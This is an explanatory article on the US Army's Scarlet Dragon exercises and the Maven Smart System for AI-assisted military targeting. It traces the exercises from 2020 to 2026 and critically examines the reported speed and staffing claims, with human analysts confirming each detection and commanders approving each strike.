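# Scarlet Dragon: the US Army's exercises in AI-assisted targeting

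## What Scarlet Dragon is and how its targeting system works

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses artificial intelligence to find targets and pass them to the units that will fire on them. The corps held the first exercise in late 2020. By 2024 it was running one nearly every three months, its deputy commander, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, said in a speech covered by MeriTalk (2024). Soldiers and software companies used the series to develop Maven Smart System, which shows images and other sensor data on one map and lets users take a target from detection to the order to fire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built most of it. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as space, now use the software, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026),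 and it has helped US forces strike targets in the war with Iran.

### A headquarters built to leave quickly

The XVIII Airborne Corps dates from 1942 and is based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, which the Army called Fort Liberty from 2023 to 2025. It commands tens of thousands of soldiers, including the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions, and must be ready to fight anywhere in the world on 18 hours' notice, according to FedScoop's *How one corps is trying to modernize the Army*. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, part of the corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the exercises for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

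Such a force may meet a large army before its own reinforcements arrive, and it has to work with whatever its command posts can carry. Lt. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, stressed to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2022 that the corps' AI ran in its field command posts and did not depend on computers at the home base, according to *Artificial intelligence, autonomy will play crucial role in warfare, general says* (Vergun, 2022). Another reason, according to Cogbill, was that long-range sensors had created a need to find and hit targets far behind an enemy's front line, where a mobile target may well have moved before a slow staff process ends. The corps' spokesman, Col. Joseph Buccino, told reporters in 2021 that the series was meant for large-scale combat, according to *US Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for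 targeting* (Wasserbly, 2021).

Scarlet Dragon developed alongside a wider plan for the corps. In the summer of 2020 the Army's chief of staff, Gen. James McConville, challenged Kurilla to build the corps of the future. Kurilla told Col. Dan Kearney, a plans officer, that he wanted to "build this AI-enabled corps" and asked how to do it, Kearney recalled in Defense One's *Learn to Use Data or Risk Dying in Battle* (2021).

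Kurilla used "AI-enabled" to mean much more than targeting software. He told the senators that the corps' approach covered culture, data literacy, data governance and infrastructure such as cloud computing. Project Ridgway, the programme that Kearney set up, covered much the same areas. Kearney complained that soldiers saved information on their own desktops or on scattered shared drives, then turned it into PowerPoint slides for a superior, so no algorithm could use it. The programme began small, and by September 2021 some 250 people had finished its four-hour basic course. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' *Dragon Innovation Newsletter* (2021), Kearney described the aim as using "today's technology, today's data analysis for today's fight".

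Kearney also wanted commanders to trust the software's output. He told Defense One that if they did not, they would second-guess it and slow down the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. That worry is reasonable if the algorithm is good, but second-guessing protects people from the mistakes of a poor one.

### From drone video to a targeting map

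Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, began in April 2017. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved a proposal by Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, to apply computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images, to drone video. Analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video, according to Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon AI chief's testimony to Congress. Although the programme's public aim was narrow, Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects, the journalist Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the programme. Google was an early partner but let its contract end in 2019, after employees protested in 2018. Cukor had hoped Google would build a digital battlefield map on which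 a soldier could click a white dot and take its coordinates for a strike. He took the idea to Palantir instead, Manson said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Palantir's prototype largely won out over rival efforts and became Maven Smart System, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. In 2020 the corps began testing whether the system could support targeting directly.

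### One target, from image to damage report

"Maven" now covers many lines of work, including the computer-vision models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that Maven Smart System is the platform on which soldiers see what the models have found and act on it. Probasco's account is older and leaves out technical details because the military was still using the system. Lyddane's *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an Army article, describes an artillery unit using the software in the Middle East. Together, the three sources give the order of the steps, but none gives the confidence a model needs before it marks an object or the time an analyst usually spends on each one.

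Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is beside a road, and a satellite or drone takes an image of the area. At night or under cloud, the image may come from synthetic aperture radar, which forms pictures from radar echoes. The software combines these feeds on a single map. In 2024, Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East and Central Asia, was using 179 data sources this way. Soldiers choose which algorithms to run and can filter for what they want to find.

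Before the system existed, Army staffs who coordinate fires (attacks with artillery, rockets, missiles or bombs) had no easy access to satellite images. Analysts went from one disconnected system to another, sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. CSIS reports Cukor as saying that 97 per cent of the time went on gathering data and 3 per cent on analysing it. His figures are better read as a complaint from long experience than as a measurement. The new method did not remove every delay in moving data, because more images need more bandwidth. Col. Melissa Solsbury, the corps' chief data officer, called this "probably the foundational problem" in Nextgov's *One Army corps sees data education as the foundation of AI-enabled targeting* (2021).

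A computer-vision model then searches the image and puts a yellow box around the launcher. Solsbury described detection in satellite images as one of the slowest parts of the kill chain, which is why the corps applied AI there. Previously, people had to look through everything themselves. Manson gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

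The box is a suggestion, and an intelligence analyst looks at the image and confirms or rejects the label. The software records the answer. Lyddane considers this step central to targeting because everything afterwards depends on having identified the object correctly. Analysts made this judgement in the older process too, but usually about something they had found themselves rather than something a machine had already labelled.

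Next the staff have to decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how much it matters compared with others. Operations officers check it against the commander's objective. The map shows nearby friendly forces and civilian populations, information that staffs used to assemble from separate sources. Probasco lists filtering targets for lawfulness among the steps that soldiers practise in the exercises, and she describes no software that makes the legal judgement for them. Software does much of the ranking. Kurilla told the Senate that the corps could identify hundreds of targets across a large area and order them against a list of priorities in seconds, work that had taken hours or sometimes days. He gave no figure for the time that people then spent checking the results.

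To help the user choose a weapon, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, launchers or other means of attack, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes electronically up the chain of command to a commander, who approves or refuses it. According to Probasco, Army doctrine already required these approvals, and the software moves the request through them faster. When staff matched munitions to targets and sought permission by hand, there were many chances for error.

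Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has given different counts of the systems in that older process: "eight or nine" in March 2026, eight disconnected screens in his testimony that May, and "six, eight, ten" in September. In all three accounts, people copied detections from one program into another.

After approval, the system sends the launcher's location to the unit that will fire, a step the corps calls a digital target pass. The location goes through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the Army's existing fire-control software, which turns it into a fire mission for a crew. In the case Lyddane describes, a team of five at an air base in Qatar could pass targets this way to the brigade's fire-control staff in Jordan. A company representative worked beside the team and took its requests for software changes.

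After the crew fires, a sensor observes the road again. Analysts judge whether the launcher is destroyed, and the system stores their assessment where the rest of the staff can see it. If the strike missed, the target can go back into the queue without anyone gathering the images again.

The system later gained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The language models answer questions about the data, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Computer vision, not the language models, still picks out objects in images, Manson told Bateman.

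### Ninety days at a time

Most public information about how the corps and its contractors built the system comes from CSET. Probasco and her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and she quotes none of them by name. The team also watched one development exercise, in June 2023. It worked under an agreement with the corps, which supplied data and access, and with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which Kraus names among the organisations that helped Cukor work on the early platform in 2018. The study is therefore good evidence of how the participants organised their work, but weaker evidence of how well the system performed, including its best-known claim, that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched a wartime one of more than two thousand. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET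 report, nonetheless uses the corps' gains as the standard for what AI might do in other military work, such as ammunition resupply.

Two officers did most to shape the method. Cukor, who ran Project Maven until late 2021, had long wanted to bring intelligence and combat operations closer together, and he knew the Pentagon's purchasing rules from overseeing acquisition officers in the Marine Corps. Col. Joe O'Callaghan, a field artilleryman, was the corps' AI fires officer and was responsible for making the software usable by artillery units. Kurilla judged both men more by how efficient the targeting became than by whether the software reached planned milestones, so they could drop an approach that wasn't working without it counting as a failure.

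The work ran in 90-day cycles. Developers wrote or changed software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and their complaints set the goals for the next round. Each exercise began with basic simulations and built up to real units firing live rounds at practice targets, so most faults could show up before anyone fired. In each cycle the corps also tested its algorithms against earlier baselines and sent them back to the companies for reworking, Cogbill said. The interval matched the experience of Lt. Gen. Christopher Donahue, who took over from Kurilla and said that on every deployment he had known, the conflict changed every 60 to 90 days, according to *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness* (Hurd and Fuentes, 2023).

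Company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines during the exercises, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. Probasco describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, told the developers, and worked with them to improve it across different conditions. Under a conventional contract, a change like that could have had to wait for a new requirement and new negotiations.

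The contracts were deliberately flexible. An Army Research Laboratory broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals, accounted for 70 per cent of the funding and let O'Callaghan set goals instead of fixed specifications. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, managed the suppliers and could bring in a company for a single cycle and drop it afterwards. At various times the programme gave the same task to competing vendors, including two user-interface designers, two cloud providers and several makers of computer-vision algorithms. Palantir started as a subcontractor to ECS and later became its equal on the contract. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed Maven's contract management in 2022 and approved of it, but urged the team to write down its procedures so that others could copy them.

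Probasco confirmed from contract records and interviews that at least 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. They included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Raytheon, as well as small firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. Just under half had fewer than 500 employees. Some started work before they had a contract, or accepted a loss, which interviewees attributed to a sense of mission and an interest in hard technical problems. The companies surely also hoped to make money later, at least those that could afford to wait. By May 2025, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS.

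The arrangement met opposition inside the military. When the Army first joined Project Maven, it gave the work to an intelligence brigade. Cukor and the corps then redirected the effort to artillery, along with money that intelligence staffs had expected to spend on analysis. Probasco found that the two groups also had different needs for the software, worked differently and had to produce different things. An intelligence staff's finished product can be a well-supported assessment, but an artillery staff needs a location it can fire at before the target moves.

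The artillery side also had doubts. One soldier said early on that AI for fires "don't [expletive] work". Probasco reports that many sceptics changed their minds with experience, but operators continued to switch algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

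## The first four exercises, 2020 to 2021, and the reported times

On a summer evening in 2020, an AI program at Fort Bragg scanned satellite images for possible targets and picked out a decommissioned tank. The program prompted soldiers in the corps' command post, who were studying the same images, to confirm its choice. After they did, the system sent an order to fire to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that the Army and Marine Corps use. Its rocket destroyed the tank. Bloomberg reported that this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. O'Callaghan, who keeps a picture of the burning tank in a conference room, said the strike "showed us the art of the possible." This account comes from a 2024 Bloomberg feature, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*.

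In the test, as in the later system, a human made a decision after the detection and before the rocket was fired. The decision was easy because the soldiers were looking at their own training ground, where they presumably knew there was a tank, and a mistake would probably have wasted little more than a rocket.

### Conflicting accounts of the first strike

Cogbill described the first exercise differently at a conference in August 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. He said soldiers from the corps worked with Marines from II Marine Expeditionary Force in late 2020. An algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the data to a Marine missile system, which struck the target.

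The launcher could be the same in both accounts, since Marines also fire HIMARS, but the tank and the season differ. The simplest explanation is that the corps fired at two tanks on two occasions. There is some support for this in Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?*, in which O'Callaghan described in October 2021 a preliminary test of the concept that the corps ran "last August". That probably means August 2020, because the corps would have had little reason to check whether the idea was sound after three exercises. A trial shot that summer, followed by a first numbered exercise with the Marines at the end of the year, would fit both accounts.

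There is also evidence that the accounts describe a single event and muddle its details. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, called the December 2020 shot the first test-fire, which rules out a rocket in the summer unless the site was counting only the numbered exercises. Cogbill moved to the corps in June 2024, two months before his speech, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. Two events still seem more likely, but neither Bloomberg's opening nor the reports of Cogbill's speech mention a second tank.

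The starting month of the numbered series is uncertain. Two outlets at an Army briefing in Washington on 11 October 2021 published different dates. Shephard Media's *Scarlet Dragon exercises AI-aided kill chain* (2021) gave September 2020, and Nextgov's report gave November 2020. Cogbill said December, according to MeriTalk. All three could be right, because a 90-day cycle that began with simulations in September would have reached its live shot in December. The Army did not publicise the series until the fourth exercise, according to Shephard Media, so the public descriptions of the first three are retrospective.

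### From two services to six

Cogbill said that neither the Army nor the joint force had sanctioned the early exercises. He called them "a pickup game" in which the corps used whatever units were available and wanted to train. The second, in March 2021, practised multi-domain operations, the Army's term for combining action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The third, in June, had twice as many units and platforms. It also tested how well their systems could work together under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services and with allies. C4ISRNET described each of these two exercises in a line and gave no results.

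Much more is known about Scarlet Dragon IV, which ran in the week of 4 October 2021, with live fire on 7 October. Software searched satellite images of 7,200 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Delaware, across four states from Virginia to Georgia. The area included several military ranges and thousands of potential targets, according to Defense One. Since the coasts of Virginia and Georgia are hundreds of kilometres apart, the total probably combines separate areas around the ranges.

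Nearly 20 platforms and units took part. The Marines sent F-35 fighters and staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes. The Air Force sent A-10 and F-15 aircraft, and the Navy sent an F-18 and an E-2 Hawkeye, a radar plane that detects distant aircraft and ships. The Army's 18th Field Artillery Brigade brought HIMARS launchers. All six US armed services had people in the exercise, and Britain, Australia and Canada sent observers. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, was also due to take part.

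The most important partner may have been the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied the satellite images. O'Callaghan said the agency was planning its image collection around what the targeting staff needed. He wanted less distance between an agency that gathers intelligence and a field unit that uses it to fire. According to Defense One, lower-level commanders were increasingly making targeting decisions that large operations centres used to make, and they needed the data too.

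The corps applied Project Maven's drone-video technology to satellite images so it could search a far larger area. Kraus notes that satellites are also less likely than drones to be hit by gunfire or jammed, an advantage in a war against a strong opponent. O'Callaghan connected the exercise to "over-the-horizon" operations, or strikes in places where the United States has no troops. The drawback of a satellite image is that it shows only one moment. A drone can keep watching a truck after it drives off, while a targeting staff with a single satellite image needs another image or sensor to know whether the truck is still there.

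The corps used both optical images and synthetic aperture radar. Solsbury said that ships and other maritime units had gathered intelligence during the exercise, so the corps could test how well those units worked with algorithms for radar images. The radar work was still less mature than the optical work, but she told reporters that the corps had taken "some really powerful steps forward" with it and expected to be "in a pretty good place" by 2022. O'Callaghan was already considering what he called correlational AI, which would go beyond image recognition by combining several kinds of evidence about a target.

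The exercise was to end with F-35s dropping two GBU-32s, satellite-guided bombs of about 1,000 pounds each, on targets that the AI had selected on a range. Bad weather led officials to call off the drops for safety reasons, and no weapon hit a target. C4ISRNET's opening sentence nevertheless describes the exercise as using AI to "find and destroy" simulated targets within a box of 10 square feet. The size of the box appears to come from the ten-digit grid reference that the bombs were to hit, which on a military map marks a square one metre on each side, or nearly 11 square feet. It reflects how precisely the staff could record a location. Without a drop, the exercise could not measure how close the bombs would have landed to the right object.

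Solsbury said the event had still "achieved machine to machine learning at scale". She may have meant that computers passed target data to one another without people retyping it, which the exercise could test in any weather.

### Crowded networks and crashing computers

Moving the data was harder than public descriptions of AI targeting suggest. Besides the shortage of bandwidth, Solsbury named poor communications as a lesson of the exercise. A headquarters near the fighting may have only a weak or interrupted connection, and large images are among the first files to be delayed. A recent communications exercise, probably the one that two Army signal battalions ran at Fort Bragg, had helped the corps work out how much data it needed and where to send it. The corps decided to make limited communications a training objective. According to Wasserbly, officials cited security and would not say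 how the data travelled from the satellites to the ground. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which part of the route was slowest.

Some of the obstacles were human, and better algorithms could do little for a targeting staff if another unit withheld the relevant information. Solsbury called brigade staff officers the main "data gatekeepers" and complained that they hoarded data because they did not see what it could show when combined with other people's. Project Ridgway was trying to change this, partly through a six-week course with Joint Special Operations Command.

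O'Callaghan's preliminary test in August exposed a different bottleneck. His team set out to count how many targets it could find in an hour and concluded that the number of decisions it could make was a better measure. There were so many decisions that older computer systems, which handled targets one at a time, crashed. The new software let the team work on many targets in parallel. Defense One published O'Callaghan's remarks before the October exercise, although some later accounts of Scarlet Dragon give the impression that the crashes happened during it.

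The story is good evidence that detection had outpaced the equipment further along the kill chain, but weaker evidence of performance. O'Callaghan said his team had "exponentially made more decisions than we even thought possible", but he did not say how many decisions it made or how many were right. The corps later adopted a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

### From 743 minutes to under one

Most claims about how much faster the corps became are based on three figures. Cogbill said in August 2024 that a digital target pass took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, in the first exercise. After the October 2021 exercise, Solsbury said the corps had cut the time for moving data from sensor to shooter by "nearly 50 percent" since its first event, but officials would not give the times behind that percentage. By August 2024, according to Cogbill, the corps could complete a target pass in under a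 minute.

If Solsbury started from the same 743 minutes, a cut of "nearly" half would leave slightly more than 370 minutes, or over six hours. This is compatible with O'Callaghan's description of computers crashing under the number of decisions, because a team can decide on hundreds of targets in an hour even if each one has waited hours for an image to arrive or for someone to send the coordinates on.

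The pace of the improvement is harder to explain. The reported time halved once in the ten months to October 2021, then fell from 370 minutes to less than one by August 2024. That is more than eight further halvings in 34 months, or about one every four months. One large change could account for this, such as replacing manual copying with a direct link, which could have removed hours of delay at once. But the numbers would look the same if the corps had started timing a shorter part of the process.

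The two reported times may not measure the same thing. In Cogbill's description of the early exercises, the AI searches the data for potential targets, and passing on the target is the last step. Under a minute is plausible for sending a target that the staff have already found and approved, since it amounts to sending a message. But 743 minutes is very long for that step alone, so the 2020 figure may also have included the search, the checking or a wait for someone to act. No official has publicly explained why it took twelve hours.

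The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an analysis of Army artillery and the law of war, divides the loop from sensor to shooter into four stages: a sensor detects the target, a fires cell validates it, a fire direction centre works out the firing solution, and the guns shoot. Each handoff adds delay. Troops can produce and send a fire mission within minutes if communications are good and authority to fire has already been delegated, but a poor network or several levels of approval can make it take much longer. A complete loop in under a minute, with a person checking the target and a commander approving it, would be faster than even the favourable case, so Cogbill's figure probably leaves out at least some of the human work. It probably also leaves out the weapon's flight, because an aircraft or a long-range rocket can take minutes to reach its target.

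Other officials have described different intervals. Solsbury spoke of moving data from sensor to shooter, and her figure cannot include a completed strike in October 2021, because no bombs were dropped. According to Hurd and Fuentes, Maj. Joseph Hamilton, an Air Force officer, said in 2023 that the corps was "significantly cutting" the time from detection to strike, but he gave no number. That interval matters most to a commander chasing a mobile target, and the corps has published less about it than about the others.

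The number of trials is also missing. The 743 minutes seems to come from a single event, perhaps the first time anyone had tried the procedure. Cogbill said a pass "can" now take under a minute, which could describe a typical result or the best one. A fair comparison would need the median of many attempts, along with the slowest cases and the failures. The corps may well have such data, since Probasco reports that the programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the system continuously. Sean Benson, the corps' senior imagery technician, said in an article from the U.S. Department of War that Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". He meant this as praise, and the loose organisation probably helped people try out ideas, but it makes the exercises a poor source of controlled measurements.

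How well the reported times support the case for AI depends on when timing starts. A faster time measured from when a sensor collects an image may reflect better computer vision. If timing starts only after an analyst has confirmed the target, the gain comes mostly from connecting computer systems, which the Army could have done without AI.

The difficulty of the targets would affect the times too. In 2020, by Cogbill's account, the algorithm had to find one inflatable tank in the open. An analyst might need a second image to confirm a harder target, such as a launcher under trees or a military truck in civilian traffic. Finding the inflatable tank counted as a success because the corps wanted the algorithm to find it. But armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys, and in a war the same detection could have led a crew to waste a missile on one.

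## Scarlet Dragon Oasis in 2023 and the exercises since

The first four exercises dealt mainly with finding targets and getting their locations to a weapon. Scarlet Dragon Oasis, the sixth, addressed another delay, the wait for senior officials to approve a strike. The corps hosted it from 23 January to 3 February 2023. CENTCOM was the main participant, the first combatant command to take that role, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon*.

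Several people from the early exercises now worked at CENTCOM. Kurilla commanded it, Buccino ran its communications, and Solsbury led a military intelligence brigade there. Cogbill, who had not yet joined the corps, was CENTCOM's deputy director of operations for fires. CENTCOM's praise for the exercise was therefore hardly independent, but the command had a practical reason to take part. Its troops in Iraq and Syria were under threat, and Buccino saw "a real opportunity to test these systems" there.

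### Live bombs and a cancelled parachute drop

Units took part in North Carolina, Georgia, Utah and Florida, and DefenseScoop also mentions live drops in California. All six US armed services participated, and Canada, Britain and Australia sent observers. *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* (Fuentes, 2023), an Army public affairs article, says it was the Space Force's first Scarlet Dragon, but the Army also says all six services took part in October 2021. Perhaps members of the Space Force attended that year without supplying any data.

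This time the Air Force dropped 500-pound GBU-38 bombs in North Carolina, and the Marine Corps dropped the heavier GBU-32s that bad weather had ruled out in 2021. HIMARS crews fired rockets in Utah. Marines and the 18th Field Artillery Brigade also practised a "rapid infiltration", in which an aircraft brings in a launcher, waits for it to fire and takes it away again. Army Apache helicopters and Air Force B-52 bombers also took part. Fuentes mentions the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile but does not say a ship fired one. The weather still forced officials to cancel some events, including a parachute operation.

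The live fire is weak evidence of how well the AI worked. Neither Fuentes nor DefenseScoop reports how close the weapons landed to their targets, or which targets the software had found. The Army's photo captions describe Air Force controllers at Fort Bragg guiding aircraft with "simulated data". DefenseScoop described the live drops as a way to "symbolize" a completed kill chain, which seems accurate.

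### Version 16 or version 17

Local commanders can approve some targets themselves. The most important and risky ones may need a decision from the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president, which could take days or weeks, Cogbill said in Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War*. Staff might have to print material in secure locations and build a presentation with more than 100 top-secret photographs and background intelligence for officials in the United States. As people passed the slides around and edited them, nobody could be sure if the current version was "16 or 17".

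The exercise tried to replace the slides with live data. An analyst would pass a target digitally up the chain of command, and everyone from that analyst to the defence secretary would see the same information in a browser. If civilians approached an enemy communications hub after analysts had identified it, a live display could show them as long as a sensor was still covering the hub, but a slide made the day before would not.

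Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Defense One that computers might be connected without a data-sharing agreement that allowed anyone to use the connection, and that the people at each end might not understand each other's terms and procedures. Nobody has published how long an approval took during Oasis, or whether the defence secretary or a stand-in made the decisions. Some of the old delay was presumably time officials spent thinking, which a live display does not obviously shorten.

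The series also gained a new sponsor with Oasis. According to MeriTalk, Cogbill said that in early 2023 the corps connected Scarlet Dragon with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and its Global Information Dominance Experiments. The office wanted to see where data failed to pass between combatant commands. It also paid for exercises, which let the corps keep its software licences.

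### Paperwork or pictures

Accounts of what AI did at Oasis differ. Solsbury described office work to Defense One: cutting and pasting, and checking that an email had reached the right people. The article adds that AI did not save time by sorting through video for targets, but this is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation. Much of what she described would not need AI, since ordinary software can check a distribution list.

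Fuentes describes AI as having a much more direct role in targeting. Hamilton, the Air Force officer, said it pulled "all actionable data from a scan" and avoided the delay of "having a team measure it out". Tech. Sgt. Matthew Ping, who worked on passing targets to aircraft, said the Army used the software to find them. Hamilton may have meant working out an object's exact coordinates, which happens after someone has spotted it, but Ping was clearly talking about detection.

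The accounts are compatible if each person described the part of the process they knew. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, had described both parts of the corps' work to DefenseScoop in December 2022. He said that after analysts check what an algorithm has flagged, software sends the case to everyone who has to validate it, including people in other countries. Kurilla, in an undated statement that Probasco reprints, credited the exercise with algorithms that identified targets and digital tools for the workflow. AI probably helped with both detection and workflow at Oasis, but the risks differ because a false detection can put the wrong object on a target list, while a misrouted email delays a strike.

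Donahue, who then commanded the corps, said that "70% of what we set out to do" had gone further than expected. For the other 30 per cent, he said, "we either met the mark or we fail." These figures don't give a failure rate, because the 30 per cent includes objectives that were met, and he did not list the objectives. The event was classified, and DefenseScoop saw none of the presentations, technologies or scenarios. It wrote that it was difficult to judge how successful the exercise had been.

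O'Callaghan admitted that the corps had failed in some areas, but said that otherwise it would not have been ambitious enough. Observers from the Army's Joint Modernization Command also liked this attitude, though it lets the corps count almost any result as encouraging. One of them, Maj. Adam Schinder, said that frequent events put less emphasis on demonstration and more on finding out what works (Koester, 2023, *Modernization leaders use Scarlet Dragon exercise to continue Project Convergence campaign*).

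### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure from the series is the size of the corps's targeting cell, about 20 people. In August 2024 Probasco wrote that the corps, using Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the Iraq war that began in 2003. The Iraq cell, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." Probasco says it is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

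Probasco does not define "performance". It could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time spent on each, or the share the staff identified correctly. She cites no source for the comparison and does not name the exercise, although CSIS places it in 2023–2024.

If the corps matched the Iraq cell's total output, each of its people did roughly 100 times as much work as each person in the Iraq cell. If it matched only the time per target, its 20 people could have handled a few targets, compared with the Iraq cell's hundreds, and done a small fraction of the work. Army Times reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", which goes beyond what Probasco wrote. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity gains, but it measures productivity only if the workloads were similar.

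The headcounts may not be comparable either. Probasco puts 20 people *in* the corps' cell, but the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which could include staff elsewhere who provided intelligence or planned missions for it. The corps' exercises also had outside help, from company engineers and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A fair comparison would count such people for both cells or for neither.

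Even with the same measure and counting method, a cell in an exercise has an easier job. Scarlet Dragon usually lasts a week or two, while a wartime cell may have to work around the clock for weeks. Twenty people in three shifts would leave six or seven on duty, with no cover for illness or a sudden rush. The exercise's organisers also know what is on the range. In Iraq the staff had to find targets among civilians and moving friendly troops, where a mistake could kill people, and checking for mistakes takes time and staff.

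The comparison also spans about 20 years in which satellites, networks and ordinary software improved, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from AI. The corps probably did save a lot of labor, because so much of the older work was collecting and copying data. No public evidence shows that 20 people could do the whole job of a wartime cell of 2,000.

At the corps' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, even if they did nothing else.

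### Counting the ammunition

After Oasis, O'Callaghan said the corps would put more emphasis on sustainment, the military's word for supply, maintenance and similar support. Faster targeting makes supply more urgent, since a unit that finds more targets can run out of rockets sooner.

Officials told DefenseScoop that the corps held an exercise every 90 to 120 days, but the full exercises seem to have been less frequent. Army Times counted at least ten between late 2020 and August 2024, or about one every five months if there were exactly ten. Smaller development events, like the one Probasco's team watched in June 2023, may explain the difference. By 2025 the corps was numbering the exercises by fiscal year and holding about three a year.

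In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026), two of the corps' logistics planners, describe how planners tracked ammunition in the second and third exercises of fiscal 2025. Officers choosing targets need to know how much ammunition is left, so planners had to keep contacting units and add up the answers by hand in time for each targeting meeting. The Army's fire-control software already logged the rounds fired in each mission, so Payne and Tan proposed sending those records to Maven Smart System, where they had built a tool to chart the stock against expected use.

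In Scarlet Dragon 25-2, from 5 to 9 May 2025, the link worked only briefly. The fire-control terminal's network address kept changing, so Palantir's engineers had to reconnect it repeatedly. In 25-3, from 11 to 15 August, the connection lasted the whole exercise and also supplied data to two other companies' systems, Govini's Ark and Rune Technologies' TyrOS. TyrOS used the data to propose ways to resupply the guns.

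Payne and Tan acknowledge the limits. They had connected a single terminal, and the fire-control software was more than 30 years old. Soldiers at the gun still typed in the type and number of rounds, so a typing error would make the count wrong. The forecast assumed that every unit would fire its full daily allowance and that every resupply mission would get through, which is unlikely in a large war. Staff therefore still needed ordinary status reports to check the stock. The connection held for five days, which is a modest result, but Payne and Tan give its dates, earlier failure and known faults. The corps has published nothing as specific about its targeting times.

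The planners next want to add to the software's target list weaponeering tables, which estimate the munitions needed against a target. Officers would then see how much ammunition a strike would require before they ordered it.

### Drones and a shared air picture

Scarlet Dragon 26-1 ran from 1 to 11 December 2025. It aimed to test a "single data layer" connecting sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the services, according to BizFayetteville's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon, advancing joint force capabilities* (2025). On 8 December artillery soldiers practised loading a HIMARS onto an Air Force C-17 transport and unloading it. New software let the launcher calculate its own position after a flight, so the crew did not have to change settings by hand. The unit received target data through Maven Smart System while it trained, according to St Clair's *Scarlet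 Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (2025).

From 9 to 11 December the corps turned to threats from the air. Ground radars and SGT STOUTs (armoured vehicles with short-range air defence weapons) tracked Apache helicopters and drones and sent the data to corps headquarters, with the aim of warning troops on the ground sooner. Apache pilots also tested whether they could identify and track the smallest class of drone. An experimental large drone released smaller ones from its wings.

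A shared air picture is harder to keep current than a map of parked vehicles because a drone can cross the area it covers in minutes. It also has to show friendly helicopters reliably, or air defence crews may shoot at them. St Clair does not say how much warning the troops gained or how many drones the sensors missed.

The next exercise took place in the week of 30 March 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) does not give its number, but it would be 26-2 in sequence. Soldiers tried using commercial data alongside military data and planned how to sustain combat for more than 14 days. The corps had learned the value of commercial data while helping Ukraine early in the Russian invasion, when US law and policy limited what a commander could do with data the military had bought.

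This exercise was also classified, and its organisers gave no measured results, but Maj. Brandon Rose, a corps planner, said it had exposed "several issues" with moving data to and from TITAN, a new Army ground station for combining intelligence. He said that logistics reports could be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reached the corps. Payne and Tan's link had evidently not solved the wider problem, which is unsurprising because their experiment used one terminal and tracked only artillery ammunition. The corps was looking at encrypted devices that would let small units send data to Maven Smart System more quickly. Rose also pointed out that an enemy can detect these transmissions and use them to find the sender.

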